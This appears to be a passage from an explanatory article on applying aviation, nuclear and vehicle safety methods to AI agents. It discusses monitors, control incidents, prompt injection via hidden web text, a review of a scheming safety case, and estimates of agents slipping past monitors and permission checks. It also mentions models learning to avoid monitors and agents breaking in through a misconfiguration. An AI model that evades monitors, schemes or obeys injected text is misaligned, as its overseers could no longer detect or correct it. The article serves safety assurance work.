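A successful replay shows that the controls catch one sequence of actions, but an agent may take a different one next time. Repairing a model through training also carries a risk that repairing a stuck valve doesn't, because the repair can change what the model learns. The agencies advise developers not to reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer only penalises a model when a monitor catches it, the model may learn to avoid the monitor.

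Another difference is that AI agents may fail faster than people can react, a warning that MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* attributes to participants in a NIST workshop. The October guidance therefore recommends automatic shutdown.

Its definition of a control incident also affects which events count toward an incident rate. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the trick doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident. An agent that falls for every such trick could therefore have no control incidents under this definition. But the examples include an agent that exploits a misconfiguration introduced by human error, which suggests that the Claude break-ins do count, even though the models had no barrier to overcome.

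### Counting broken assumptions

A safety case rests on assumptions, and some of them will turn out to be wrong. Companies following UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, track *safety performance indicators*, which are measures of how often events contradict a claim in the safety case. If the case assumes that a car's cameras and radar will rarely miss the same pedestrian, the company counts how often both do. A shared miss is evidence against the case even if the pedestrian was on the pavement and in no danger.

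An AI developer whose safety case assumes that test agents can't reach the internet could count outgoing connections. A single connection would show that the assumption is false. In the Claude break-ins, such a count could have exposed the misconfiguration before any model attacked anyone. Assumptions are also likely to fail more often than harm occurs, so a developer can learn from these failures sooner. But this method works only for assumptions that somebody has written down.

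In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The company argued that a model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled person to cause such harm, and that tests indicated Gemini lacked at least one of them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month review of the safety case, done with little contact with the company. The reviewers praised the case's clarity and the decision to publish it, but found serious gaps. One concerned how long the case stays valid. Google's policy was to assume that if a model stayed below the alert threshold, so would any model developed before the next regular test. But the case may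 depend on models lacking awareness of their situation, which developers are working to increase because it makes models more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, in effect a safety performance indicator.

Severe harm may not require stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything. These examples show that ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous mistake, but they are weaker evidence that it would miss a deliberate attack.

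The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the case to decide on Gemini's release or had written it only as research. Anthropic publishes risk reports for a similar purpose, and the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed the one on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Outside review of this kind is still much less formal than aircraft certification.

### What carries over to AI

Aviation's rule against single failures probably transfers best. A developer can require that no single wrong decision by a model be enough to cause a catastrophe, without knowing how often the model decides wrongly. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's but restricting its authority like an untrusted account's, with permission checks it can't override.

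Development assurance transfers badly to AI systems because it begins with a complete set of requirements. Nobody can write down the right answer to everything a person might ask a chatbot, so nobody can verify a chatbot against a complete specification. An invoice sorter with ten categories can be specified much more completely.

Failure rates are also harder to interpret for AI models than for mechanical parts. A valve sticks at random times, so its past failure rate is a fair guide to next year's, whereas a model's failures depend on what people ask. Rabanser and colleagues describe agents that may handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". The failure rate of such an agent depends on how many customers use each phrase. Conventional software has the same problem, which is partly why aviation relies on development assurance for software instead of failure rates.

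Fault trees need components that engineers can examine separately. In an AI agent, one model may plan the task, choose the tools and check the result. A single misunderstanding might then affect all three steps, even if a diagram shows them as separate boxes. Barrett and colleagues could not even tell whether Google's safety case covered the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards.

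Shared training also causes trouble on a larger scale, because a thousand copies of one model may all misread an instruction in the same way, whereas a company's employees have different habits and blind spots.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Sceptics argue that fault trees for AI would turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. Suppose a developer estimates that an agent meets a malicious web page once in 10,000 tasks, follows its instructions one time in 100, gets past the monitor one time in 100 and gets past a permission check one time in 1,000. Multiplying these gives one harmful action per 100 billion tasks. If all four probabilities are really five times higher, the true figure is one per 160 million tasks. If instead the monitor misses every attack that fools the agent, the risk is 100 times the original estimate.

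Barrett and colleagues took a similar view when they reviewed Google's evidence. They described it as weak or moderate confirmation and left numerical likelihoods out of their main text because such numbers would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main dispute was whether the tests measured the right abilities, which more careful arithmetic wouldn't settle.

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review panel concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and that it was impossible to tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The regulator stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable in January 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It began with a small leak, and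 human error made it much worse. The study had used fault and event trees to identify both as major sources of risk, so it had directed engineers to the right problems even though its overall estimate was doubtful.

The best reply to the sceptics is that an event tree can show which safeguard matters most and which assumption needs testing, even if nobody believes the final figure. The FAA declines to calculate some probabilities, such as those of flight-crew errors, because it doesn't consider numerical assessments of them feasible. Evacuations vary too much for anyone to estimate their likelihood, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests for some emergency equipment.

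Developers can also leave out the estimates they can't defend. In the example of the malicious web page, the agent's judgement and the monitor are hard to assess, but the permission check is ordinary code. If it stops 3,000 varied and realistic test attacks without a miss, the rule of three supports a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. Assuming that the agent always obeys the page and the monitor never helps, the developer could still claim no more than one harmful action per 10 million tasks. That claim depends on malicious pages staying rare, which is up to the attackers. If they put one in front of the agent on every task, the developer could claim only that there would be no more than one harmful action per 1,000 tasks.
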